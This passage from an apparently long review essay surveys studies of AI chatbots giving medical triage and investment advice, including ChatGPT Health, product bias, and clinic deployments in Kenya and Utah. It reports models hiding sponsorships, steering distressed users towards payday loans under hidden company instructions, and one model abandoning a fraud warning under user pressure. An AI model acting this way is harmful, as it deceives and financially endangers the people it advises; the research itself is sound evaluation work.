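In half of the prompts, the patient reported someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. Where the doctors had accepted two letters, adding such an opinion increased the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. That is a fourfold increase, although the study reports an odds ratio of 11.7 from a statistical model that compares answers to the same vignette.

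This influence was mostly harmless here. Of the 32 answers that changed when the prompt included an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Some of the opinions were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and just over half of all the changes in the experiment were towards less urgent care. Where there was only one correct letter, under-triage was slightly less common with the opinion (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, but the difference was not statistically significant.

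The findings about suicidal patients are more troubling. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line number, separately from its reply. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared with all 16 answers when the prompt contained only his symptoms and history, but with none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal blood results.

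The researchers then expanded the test to seven scenarios of this kind, each with and without test results, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only 4 of them. It appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had thought of a method, but in 23 of 32 answers to a patient who had not. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that users cannot learn when to rely on a safeguard this erratic.

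### The reply: did the format cause the failures?

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to Healthcare Brew (2026) that health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold differently than they did in the study. According to Medical Economics, the company explained that patients can answer follow-up questions and add context. The study's prompt prevented this by instructing ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

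Ramaswamy and colleagues had already heard a similar objection from a reviewer. They replied that fixed letters made the results reproducible and avoided subjective interpretation afterwards, but they added the forced choice to the study's limitations. They also argued that real users would give less complete information than their vignettes did, so performance in practice was unlikely to be better. The Oxford trial supports their point about incomplete information, but their conclusion does not necessarily follow, because a chatbot that can ask questions may recover some of what is missing.

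*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection in two experiments. The first used 17 new scenarios that LLMs wrote under a doctor's direction. In the most striking part, five models each answered questions about an asthma attack 25 times when they had to choose a letter and 25 times in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care but recommended emergency care every time in its own words. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with letters and 25 times in its own words, and Gemini 3 Flash was correct 6 and 25 times. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

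An earlier version of the paper reported only this experiment and concluded that the format, "not model capability", drove the failures. The second experiment led the researchers to narrow that claim. They gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, in four formats that combined two wordings (the original or a rewrite in a patient's style with the same facts) with two types of reply (a letter or free text). Two LLMs then converted the free-text replies into letters.

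| Wording and form of reply | Answers in the range the doctors accepted | Emergency answers under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style, free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the free-text replies did worse than the letter answers, especially in emergencies. All the emergency percentages come from the same four vignettes about asthma and ketoacidosis, so they are no better a guide to emergencies in general than the original 52%. But they show how much results on the same cases can depend on the form of the answer.

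Much of the apparent failure in the free replies came from converting them into letters. When a patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis but gave no test results, the models typically told him to check his glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The LLMs that did the conversion had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded this advice as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. None of the free replies to the emergency vignettes scored lower than C.

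Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free replies made more urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question. A doctor on the phone might do the same. But such advice is safe only if the patient gets the missing information, understands it and acts on it. Many participants in the Oxford trial failed to act on their chatbots' correct suggestions. A man with no ketone strips at home may remember "get seen today" but forget what he was supposed to do if he couldn't test his ketones.

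The reply therefore weakens the 52% figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because it was not available in Australia, where they work. Their results also suggest that the letters don't explain all of the under-triage, since six other models under-triaged emergencies in only 17% of their answers in the original format. The comparison isn't exact, because they ran each vignette only in its basic form. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that form, but four cases are too few for a useful comparison.

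The reply has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. The models answered each format separately, so the experiment cannot fully distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Only one doctor checked the rewritten vignettes and a sample of the scoring. Every test ended after the model's first response, so the models never received answers to their questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers. That would be an improvement, but a scripted patient always answers what the model asks. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real people before any deployment, and their failed simulations are a good reason to use both kinds of test.

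### How a rubric scores advice

Letters are a crude way to score medical advice, and the main alternative is a rubric. Doctors write criteria for each question, some that add points for what a good reply should contain and some that deduct points for what it should not. A person or another LLM decides which criteria the reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

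OpenAI developed HealthBench, which uses rubrics, alongside ChatGPT Health. Referring people for emergency care is one of HealthBench's main themes. According to the Peer Review File, 262 physicians listed types of situation, which then became 5,000 synthetic conversational prompts. When a reviewer recommended HealthBench as a source of more realistic prompts, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied in the same file that its cases, like their own, did not come from real patients.

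A rubric can reward a model for asking a good question or explaining a risk clearly, which a letter cannot. But somebody has to decide how much each is worth. A rubric for the 84-year-old woman deciding about a blood thinner might give 5 points for recommending the drug, 4 for stating the bleeding risk correctly and 3 for asking whether she fears a stroke or a bleed more. A reply that recommends the drug and states the risk would score 9 out of 12, or 75%. A reply that states the risk and asks what she fears, but leaves the decision to her, would score 7, or 58%. If the doctors had given 3 points for the recommendation and 5 for the question, the two scores would be reversed.

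Both versions of the rubric could be medically accurate, but they differ on how far an adviser should steer a patient. The first also assumes that the drug is right for her, which depends on how she weighs a stroke against a bleed. If developers train or select models to score well on such a rubric, the doctors' priorities will shape advice to people who never saw it and might have disagreed with it.

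A benchmark's average can also obscure rare but dangerous failures. A model that scored zero on ten life-threatening cases out of 5,000 would lose at most 0.2 percentage points from its overall score. A company could easily offset that loss by improving the style of the model's other replies. To reveal such failures, testers have to report results for life-threatening cases separately, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

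Triage letters also contain value judgments, though less visible ones. Suppose one in 200 patients with certain symptoms will become dangerously ill at home. Sending all 200 to hospital prevents one disaster and causes 199 wasted trips, so it is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 199 times as bad as a wasted trip. Doctors who agree about the risk may disagree about how much worse the disaster is, particularly if their emergency departments are already full.

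The three doctors who set the correct triage letters for the ChatGPT Health study agreed closely, but all three co-wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. The doctor who checked the scoring for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not share their view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Some of what a benchmark counts as a model's error may therefore be a disagreement between doctors. The disagreement over the asthma patient doesn't make the original answer wrong, and it would be reckless to choose the less urgent answer merely because doctors disagree.

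Testers also have to count errors in both directions, since a chatbot could catch every emergency by sending everybody to hospital. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports one set of results in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 identified all 28 emergencies but gave the expected answer in only 42% and 46% of all cases, because they tended to recommend care that was more urgent than necessary. Whether recommending overly urgent care is better than missing a few emergencies again depends partly on values.

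### Were these moral failures?

An expert quoted in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* said LLMs are least safe at the extremes, "where judgment separates missed emergencies from needless alarm". Judgment can mean the medical skill of estimating how likely a patient is to get worse, or the partly moral skill of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The ketoacidosis answers look like a failure of medical knowledge. A conscientious doctor who believed that mild ketoacidosis could wait would make the same mistake, and reading a textbook would correct it. The asthma answers are harder to classify, because ChatGPT Health mentioned the warning sign but gave it too little weight. It may have underestimated the danger or treated it as more acceptable than a doctor would.

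ChatGPT Health's other errors point towards the first explanation. If it had given too little weight to missed emergencies, we would expect it to have also told people with minor complaints to stay at home, but it sent most of them to a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it tends to choose the middle of the urgency scale, perhaps because its training data contained few extreme cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in cases where the doctors accepted either a visit within 24 to 48 hours or an immediate trip to the emergency department, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time.

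The failures in the Oxford trial were mostly in communication. An adviser who cared about the student with the headache would ask how it had started, but so would an indifferent adviser following a checklist that included the question. As on the debt helpline, any moral understanding could come from whoever wrote the checklist.

The crisis banner's fault comes closest to a moral failure. Anyone who understands why a suicidal man should have a crisis line number can see that a normal blood test makes no difference. Haas and colleagues would use this kind of irrelevant change to test moral competence, and ChatGPT Health's safeguard failed in 16 answers out of 16. The company could still correct most of the fault with a simple rule that shows the banner whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts, and outside testers could check every new version against it. The rule would miss people who express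 such thoughts indirectly, such as a woman who says only that she has been a burden to her daughter for long enough.

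## Experiments on AI investment advice

A brain scan can show within hours whether bleeding caused a patient's headache. No test shows so quickly whether a saver should have bought a share fund, because a gain or loss doesn't prove whether the advice was good.

The saver with the mortgage should repay the bank because he would lie awake over a loss. A chatbot that tells him to invest has advised him badly, but he has an even chance of ending the year better off for it. Another saver, who minds losses less, could follow sound advice to invest and lose money.

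Medical outcomes are uncertain too, as the blood thinner shows, but researchers can learn a lot about a drug by following 1,000 patients for a year, because one patient's stroke doesn't cause another's. If 1,000 savers hold the same fund, they all lose money in the same crash, so we learn little more from following them for a year than from following one.

It can also take a long time to find out which of two advisers is better. Suppose one adviser's portfolios return an average of 1 percentage point a year more than another's, but the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 points. After *n* years, the standard error of the average gap is 5/√*n* points, so it would take 100 years for a 1-point gap to be twice its standard error.

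### What testers can check at once

Simulation can test investment advice without waiting for real outcomes. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares LLM advice with the best choices in a mathematical model of saving and investing over a lifetime. The results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about markets and what people want.

Testers can also look for faults that don't depend on what the market does next. They can add up the fees and see how much of a client's money the advice puts into one company. To check for conflicts of interest, they can tell the chatbot that a fund pays commission and see whether it recommends that fund more often. Asking the same question twice tests consistency, and changing the client's circumstances tests whether the advice fits the client.

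Some faults in investment advice are visible in a single answer. The scoring guide for *ShiJianBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI investment advisers, penalises promises of guaranteed returns, invented facts about products, and advice that ignores a client's goals or limits. These faults make an answer bad advice even if the client makes money, though an answer without them may still not be the best advice.

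### Finding out what the client wants

To tailor advice, an adviser must learn what the client wants, but many clients don't know how to say it. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether an LLM could find out by asking. They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results from 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor with three preferences, such as wanting regular dividends, then played that investor in a conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

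The LLM identified 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human financial expert. It did about as well as the expert with an investor who wanted growth. With one who took risks on undervalued companies, it identified only 53%, close to guessing, compared with the expert's 89%. Some participants confused financial terms or contradicted themselves. One asked for shares that don't rise and fall with the economy, but also for companies that sell non-essential goods, whose sales do rise and fall with it. The LLM sometimes failed to sort out such contradictions and recorded preferences the investor didn't have.

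Participants then discussed four companies with the LLM and ranked them as investments. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.11 when the LLM had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it used information from the first conversation. In the latter case, the average was 0.48 when the LLM had captured more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't, which means those participants tended to favour the wrong companies.

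Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the personalised adviser and the generic one about equally on trust and on understanding their needs.

In another part of the experiment, 31 participants compared an "extroverted" adviser with a "conscientious" one. The average correlation was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one, yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to skip serious drawbacks. Several participants found it clear, assertive and cheerful, and found the conscientious one less confident.

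According to the paper's summary, people were also more satisfied with the extroverted adviser. Their ratings were slightly higher (5.6 compared with 5.3), but the difference was not statistically significant. They reported more emotional trust in it, but only when both advisers had understood the investor. Takayanagi and colleagues also don't report that the gap in the rankings was significant. The instructions for the extroverted adviser made it low in conscientiousness, so the two personalities differed in more than cheerfulness. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a friendly manner makes advice worse. It does suggest that client ratings are a poor way to choose between advisers, which is a problem for Lo and Ross's idea of improving LLMs through feedback.

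### Favourite products

An adviser could understand a client perfectly and still recommend the same few companies to her as to everyone else. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They wrote 16,200 prompts that varied the budget, investment length, risk tolerance, market conditions and product type. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 567,000 responses.

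Zhi and colleagues measured bias with the Gini index, which economists often use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every product gets the same amount of money and approaches 1 when one product gets almost all of it. The index averaged about 0.93 across models and types of product. Qwen-Plus, Alibaba's model, put 31.57% of the money it allocated to shares into Apple. GPT-4o typically named three or four companies at a time, and it included Microsoft in about 83% of its answers. Four instructions telling the models to be fair or to think step by step lowered the index by only 0.02 on average.

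The Gini index of 0.93 is less informative than it looks. It covers only products that a model named at least once, so a model that told everyone to buy only Apple would score 0. The figure is also not compared with the market. A fund that tracks the whole stock market would have a high Gini index too, because it puts far more money into Apple than into a small company, and many experts consider such funds sensible.

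The share going to Apple is more worrying, since no broad index fund held anything like 31.57% in one company. And a portfolio of three or four shares is risky whichever companies they are, because one bankruptcy could destroy a quarter of it or more. A tester can see that at once. (The prompts did ask for shares and forbade explanations, so the models could not recommend a fund instead or add a warning.)

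Chatbots also differ in the types of investment they recommend. When clients could choose between types, Qwen-Plus put 65% of their money into mutual funds, GPT-4o favoured savings accounts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured shares. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) likewise reports that each model has a different default risk profile, with Llama more cautious than GPT. If a saver doesn't mention how she feels about risk, the advice she gets may therefore depend on which chatbot she uses.

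### Advice that depends on one answer

Most chatbots adjust their advice to a client's stated attitude to risk, but they may adjust it to little else. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this "heuristic collapse": a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. Each answer can look sensible on its own, so someone has to compare many answers to see the problem.

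Ross and Lo generated 1,000 imaginary clients, varying their age, income, savings, debts, dependants, risk tolerance and other traits so that the main financial traits were almost unrelated to each other. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 products. Ross and Lo trained a simple statistical model to predict the LLMs' allocations from the clients' traits. This let them estimate how much each trait contributed to the prediction, even though they had no access to the LLMs' internal workings.

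The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each trait's share of the predictive weight. It would be 0.1 if ten traits mattered equally (10 × 0.1²) and 1 if only one mattered. For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks it was 0.78, nearly all of which came from risk tolerance, whose share was 88% (0.88² ≈ 0.77). In the full version of GPT-5.4, risk tolerance had a share of 55%, so the newer model's allocations depended more on the client's other traits.

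Searching the web before answering reduced the weight GPT-4o gave to risk tolerance from 82% to 42% in its cash allocations, but only from 88% to 81% in its share allocations. In three of the four models, it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

This matters legally because advice has to suit the client. Ross and Lo explain that suitability depends on both willingness and capacity to take risk. Willingness is how the client feels about losses, and capacity is how large a loss she could bear, given her income, her savings and how soon she will need the money. An adviser who asks about debts and then disregards the answer is ignoring information relevant to the client's capacity.

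### A suitability check

A test for this could use two invented people, Anna and Tom. Both are 40, earn the same salary, have £30,000 in savings, and describe themselves as "moderately aggressive" investors. Anna has no debts or dependants and spends £1,500 a month. Tom supports a partner and two children, spends £2,800 a month, and owes £12,000 on a credit card at 22% interest.

Suppose a chatbot tells both Anna and Tom to put £24,000 into shares and keep £6,000 in cash. This is reasonable for Anna, whose cash would last four months if she lost her job. Tom's cash would last about two months, and he would keep paying £2,640 a year in interest on his card. Paying off the card would save him that interest for certain, whereas the same £12,000 in shares would have to return 22% a year to match it.

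Advisers could disagree about what Tom should do after clearing the card. He would have £18,000 left. If he kept six months' spending in cash (£16,800), he could invest £1,200, and if he kept three months' (£8,400), he could invest £9,600. A fair test would accept any amount in that range. It would fail the chatbot for recommending £24,000, even if shares then doubled in price. It would also fail a chatbot that mentioned Tom's debt and children in its explanation but still recommended £24,000. The tester could also change the names of Tom's children, which should not affect the recommendation.

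This test requires someone to decide beforehand which facts matter, but it doesn't require a stock market forecast. Ross and Lo's method requires neither, because they claim only that no single trait should determine the advice.

Their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that current LLMs are probably not suitable as financial advisers. They tested only OpenAI's models, with invented clients and no opportunity to ask questions. A trait with a small average share can also matter greatly for the few clients for whom it should. For example, a model might be right to change its advice only for people with crippling debts. The researchers also cite others who consider it broadly appropriate for advice to follow stated risk tolerance, as standard investment theory recommends.

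### When the client's answer changes

Even if risk tolerance deserves most of the weight, a client's answer to one question may not measure it well. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey in which the same households reported their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009. In 41% of the households, the same person gave a different answer the second time. The 2008 financial crisis may explain some of the changes, but in a separate study, answers also shifted over six months without a crisis.

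Bakshi and colleagues gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of these households. They asked for advice once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. Changing the answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. For a household with $100,000 in savings, a different mood on the day of the questionnaire could move about $30,000 into or out of the stock market.

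Telling the models that they must act in the client's best interest made little difference. This result counts against the proposal to govern AI advisers with broad legal standards, at least if the advisers' only guidance is a sentence in their instructions.

A clarifying question worked much better. In one test, the models asked clients about their answer before giving advice. When a client corrected a mistaken answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When a client confirmed that her attitude really had changed, the advice still changed with it. The clients' replies were scripted, though, and real clients may be as unsure the second time as the first.

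Human advisers are not necessarily better at this. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study in which an LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice was. Human advice was therefore steadier, but not necessarily more suitable, because advisers may follow their own preferences, as in the Canadian study of households.

### Warning investors about fraud

Advice about fraud is easier to test than advice about suitability, because a fraudulent investment is wrong for everyone. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, found that chatbots did not encourage investors who were already excited about a scam. Powdthavee had predicted that they would, as one might expect given how readily chatbots take people's side in personal quarrels.

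Powdthavee wrote twelve scenarios. Three described ordinary funds, three described risky but legal investments, and six described frauds or investments so suspicious that nobody should recommend them. One was a private fund that had supposedly returned 12% every year for nine years, including during the 2008 crisis, with a secret strategy and an auditor nobody could verify. The investor either asked neutrally for an assessment or was already enthusiastic, and then kept arguing for the investment in two further messages. He ran 3,360 such conversations with seven models, and also asked 1,201 American adults to play the adviser.

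In their first replies, none of the models endorsed any of the six bad investments, but 13% to 14% of the people did. On a scale where 5 is an unambiguous warning of fraud, the models' warnings averaged 4.57 for the neutral investor and 4.64 for the enthusiastic one. When the investor pushed back, 16% to 26% of the people who had given a warning dropped it, compared with 0% to 8% for the models, depending on the type of fraud and how the investor had begun. Models that had advised against an investment switched to endorsing it in only 9 of 3,350 replies.

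Some differences between models don't show in the averages. GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.3 points after the first push. In one conversation about the private fund, it dropped its warning and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger under pressure, but Gemini's were weak for the risky legal investments, averaging 1.9, below the 3 that Powdthavee considered the minimum.

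The models also endorsed good investments less often than the people did. They endorsed the ordinary funds 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the people, partly because the scoring did not count a reply as an endorsement if it told the investor to consult a professional first. An adviser can avoid every fraud by never recommending anything, but a saver who then keeps her pension in cash for 30 years also loses money.

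The people in the comparison were not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is better than a licensed adviser. A chatbot may still be a better guide than the relative whom many people would otherwise ask. Real frauds are also often less obvious than those in the experiment. Another weakness is that GPT-4o scored the replies, including its own, and Powdthavee did not carry out the planned check against human scorers. However, a second LLM largely agreed with GPT-4o's scores on a sample of 250 replies.

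In the main experiment, the models had no instructions from a company. When Powdthavee added instructions to keep users satisfied and engaged, the models still warned about every fraud, but their warnings were 0.44 points weaker.

### When somebody pays for the recommendation

Companies now have a stronger reason to influence what a chatbot recommends. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT advertising was generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models behave when the user's interests conflict with the company's.

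Most of the experiments concerned flights. The models played a booking assistant, and instructions hidden from the user encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The user had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they did so for 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When models suggested a sponsored flight to a user who had asked for a different one, they often did not disclose the sponsorship (89% of the time for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus).

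In an experiment closer to financial advice, a user described being in financial trouble to a chatbot sponsored by payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and ten models that anyone can download did so in 95.8% of theirs.

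Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply advised against such loans. They read 30 replies and estimated that this affected fewer than 2%. A more important limitation is that they instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsors. The experiment shows that these models will usually follow a company's instructions to steer a desperate person towards a bad loan, but not that any company has given such instructions. Neither team tested the advertisements that ChatGPT users see, or a sponsored pension or investment fund.

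Users can partly protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When they did this, the downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time instead of 47%. But Maier and colleagues don't think this solves the problem of harmful products. Someone who needs £200 by Friday may not think to ask for a table, and a table of three payday lenders wouldn't help them much.

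Companies also cannot be relied on to disclose sponsorship voluntarily. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which labelling a product as advertising made users trust the AI less, even when they had asked about that kind of product. Ordinary tests of ability may not reveal paid influence, because instructing a model to serve advertisements lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%, according to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). To detect it, a tester has to ask for the same advice with and without a sponsor and compare the answers.

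### Which results should surprise a believer in moral understanding?

The results of the fraud experiment would be surprising if honest advice required moral understanding. The people who played the adviser presumably understood why it is wrong to lead a friend into a scam, but some of them recommended the scams, probably because they didn't recognise them. The models identified the scams and repeated their warnings to investors who didn't want to hear them, though nobody has shown that the models understand why fraud is wrong.

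She could reply that the models learned from regulators' warnings and victims' stories, whose writers did grasp it, and that the frauds were textbook cases. She could also have predicted the payday lender result from her position. GPT-4o was one of the models that never endorsed a fraud in a first reply, yet it promoted a payday lender in every trial when instructed to. An adviser who refused to endorse a scam because it would ruin the client ought to hesitate to recommend a payday loan for the same reason. Payday loans are legal in many places, so the cases aren't identical, but the harm to the borrower is easy to see.

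This looks like moral performance without moral competence. Even so, the debt helpline's script already contains the remedy, a rule against recommending loans from a company that funds the helpline. A chatbot's developer could adopt the same rule, and an outsider could insert a sponsor to test whether the chatbot follows it. But the developer has a financial reason not to adopt the rule, because it takes the sponsor's money.

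Rules help less when a client says she will take no risk at all. Bakshi and colleagues found that the models normally advised such clients to put 4% of their money into stocks. When given a note that answers like hers are often unreliable, the models raised this to 22%. The higher figure might leave her better off in retirement, but it overrides what she said she wanted. If she is 35 and has never heard that inflation reduces the value of savings, a good adviser would explain this and ask again. But he should leave her money where it is if she watched her parents lose their house in a crash and knows exactly how much growth she is giving up.

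## Doctors reviewing AI, and AI reviewing doctors: Kenya and Utah

If a chatbot can't tell when to question a client's wishes, a company could have a qualified person review the chatbot's advice before the client acts on it. Medicine is now trying two opposite forms of review. In Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, a clinician treats the patient while an LLM checks her notes. In Utah, an AI system decides whether to renew a prescription, and doctors check all of its decisions at first and only a sample later.

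### An LLM that checks the clinician's notes

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers often have no senior colleague to consult.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, it sends her notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a comment. Green means no concerns, and yellow means a moderate concern that she can read or ignore. Red means a possible danger, such as missing vital signs, and she must acknowledge the alert before continuing. She still makes the decision and can leave everything unchanged.

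Njeri, a clinician who uses the tool, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home on any other day. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch the problem, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. To find out how often this happens, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics in early 2025, though the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. Penda had randomly given half its clinicians access to the tool. Then 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

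Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors, which it considered serious flaws, in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The panel may have been strict, and when two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than by chance.

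The study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors on the panel, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of its employees were co-authors. The panel did not know which group each note came from, which protects against some bias, but it judged the notes rather than the care. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes about a fifth longer than their colleagues', partly because the tool prompts for more detail. Some of the improvement may have been in how clinicians described their work.

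### Alerts that nobody acted on

An alert helps only if the clinician acts on it. In the first month, visits ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often among clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts as among those who couldn't. Penda then made the program faster, appointed respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, and showed each clinician how her record of unresolved alerts compared with her colleagues' records. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the program recorded alerts without displaying them.

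One patient died in each group. In the AI group, the patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The program produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check on the child's breathing, but this happened in the first month, when alerts did not always appear, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, the patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The program flagged the case, but the study hid its alerts from clinicians in that group.

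The program could detect the danger without understanding why death matters. But a human colleague who had read the same notes would have warned the clinician, whatever the study's design required. Goodwill could have helped this patient by leading someone to depart from instructions. Penda can also get the alert to the clinician by turning on the display, which doesn't require the software to have goodwill.

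### Better notes without a clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes directly. It randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in designing the trial or analysing the results.

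Researchers called patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then judged whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but under 9% of those in the other group. Neither result is conclusive, since the adjusted odds could plausibly have been anywhere from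 45% lower to 8% higher.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. They estimated that AI Consult prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A benefit of that size could still be worthwhile, because the model cost about 4 cents per patient. If the estimate of 5 is right, Penda would spend about $8 on the model for each failure prevented, not counting staff and software.

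The six doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or definitely unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians who received the alerts fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewing doctors considered only 284 of these decisions justified. At least 634 of the other 716 decisions concerned advice they had rated safe and appropriate, since they had rated only 82 alerts as neutral or worse.

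Clinicians in Kenya therefore seem to have ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. They may sometimes have known something that wasn't in the notes, such as a patient's worried remark that they heard but didn't type. AI Consult works only from the record. Software without moral understanding is fairly tolerable in this arrangement, because a person who might have that understanding is in the room throughout.

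### An AI that renews prescriptions

In Utah, the patient starts with the AI. Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video appointments with doctors, agreed to a pilot with the state in October 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed, although the title calls it a draft.

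A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks a prescription database for more recent changes. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or other illnesses. It also asks about her allergies and other medicines. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

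The pilot covers 190 medicines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. The state's list includes contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The pilot excludes controlled substances, which carry a risk of abuse. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it also excludes pain medicines, but the state's list includes the pain relievers ibuprofen and naproxen.

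It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners for people with atrial fibrillation. Suppose the 84-year-old woman had decided to take apixaban and now wanted a renewal. The system would ask about bleeding and should hand her request to a doctor if she reported any. But none of its eight listed checks covers whether she still thinks avoiding a stroke is worth the risk of a bleed. She may have requested the renewal because she does, or only because she was running low.

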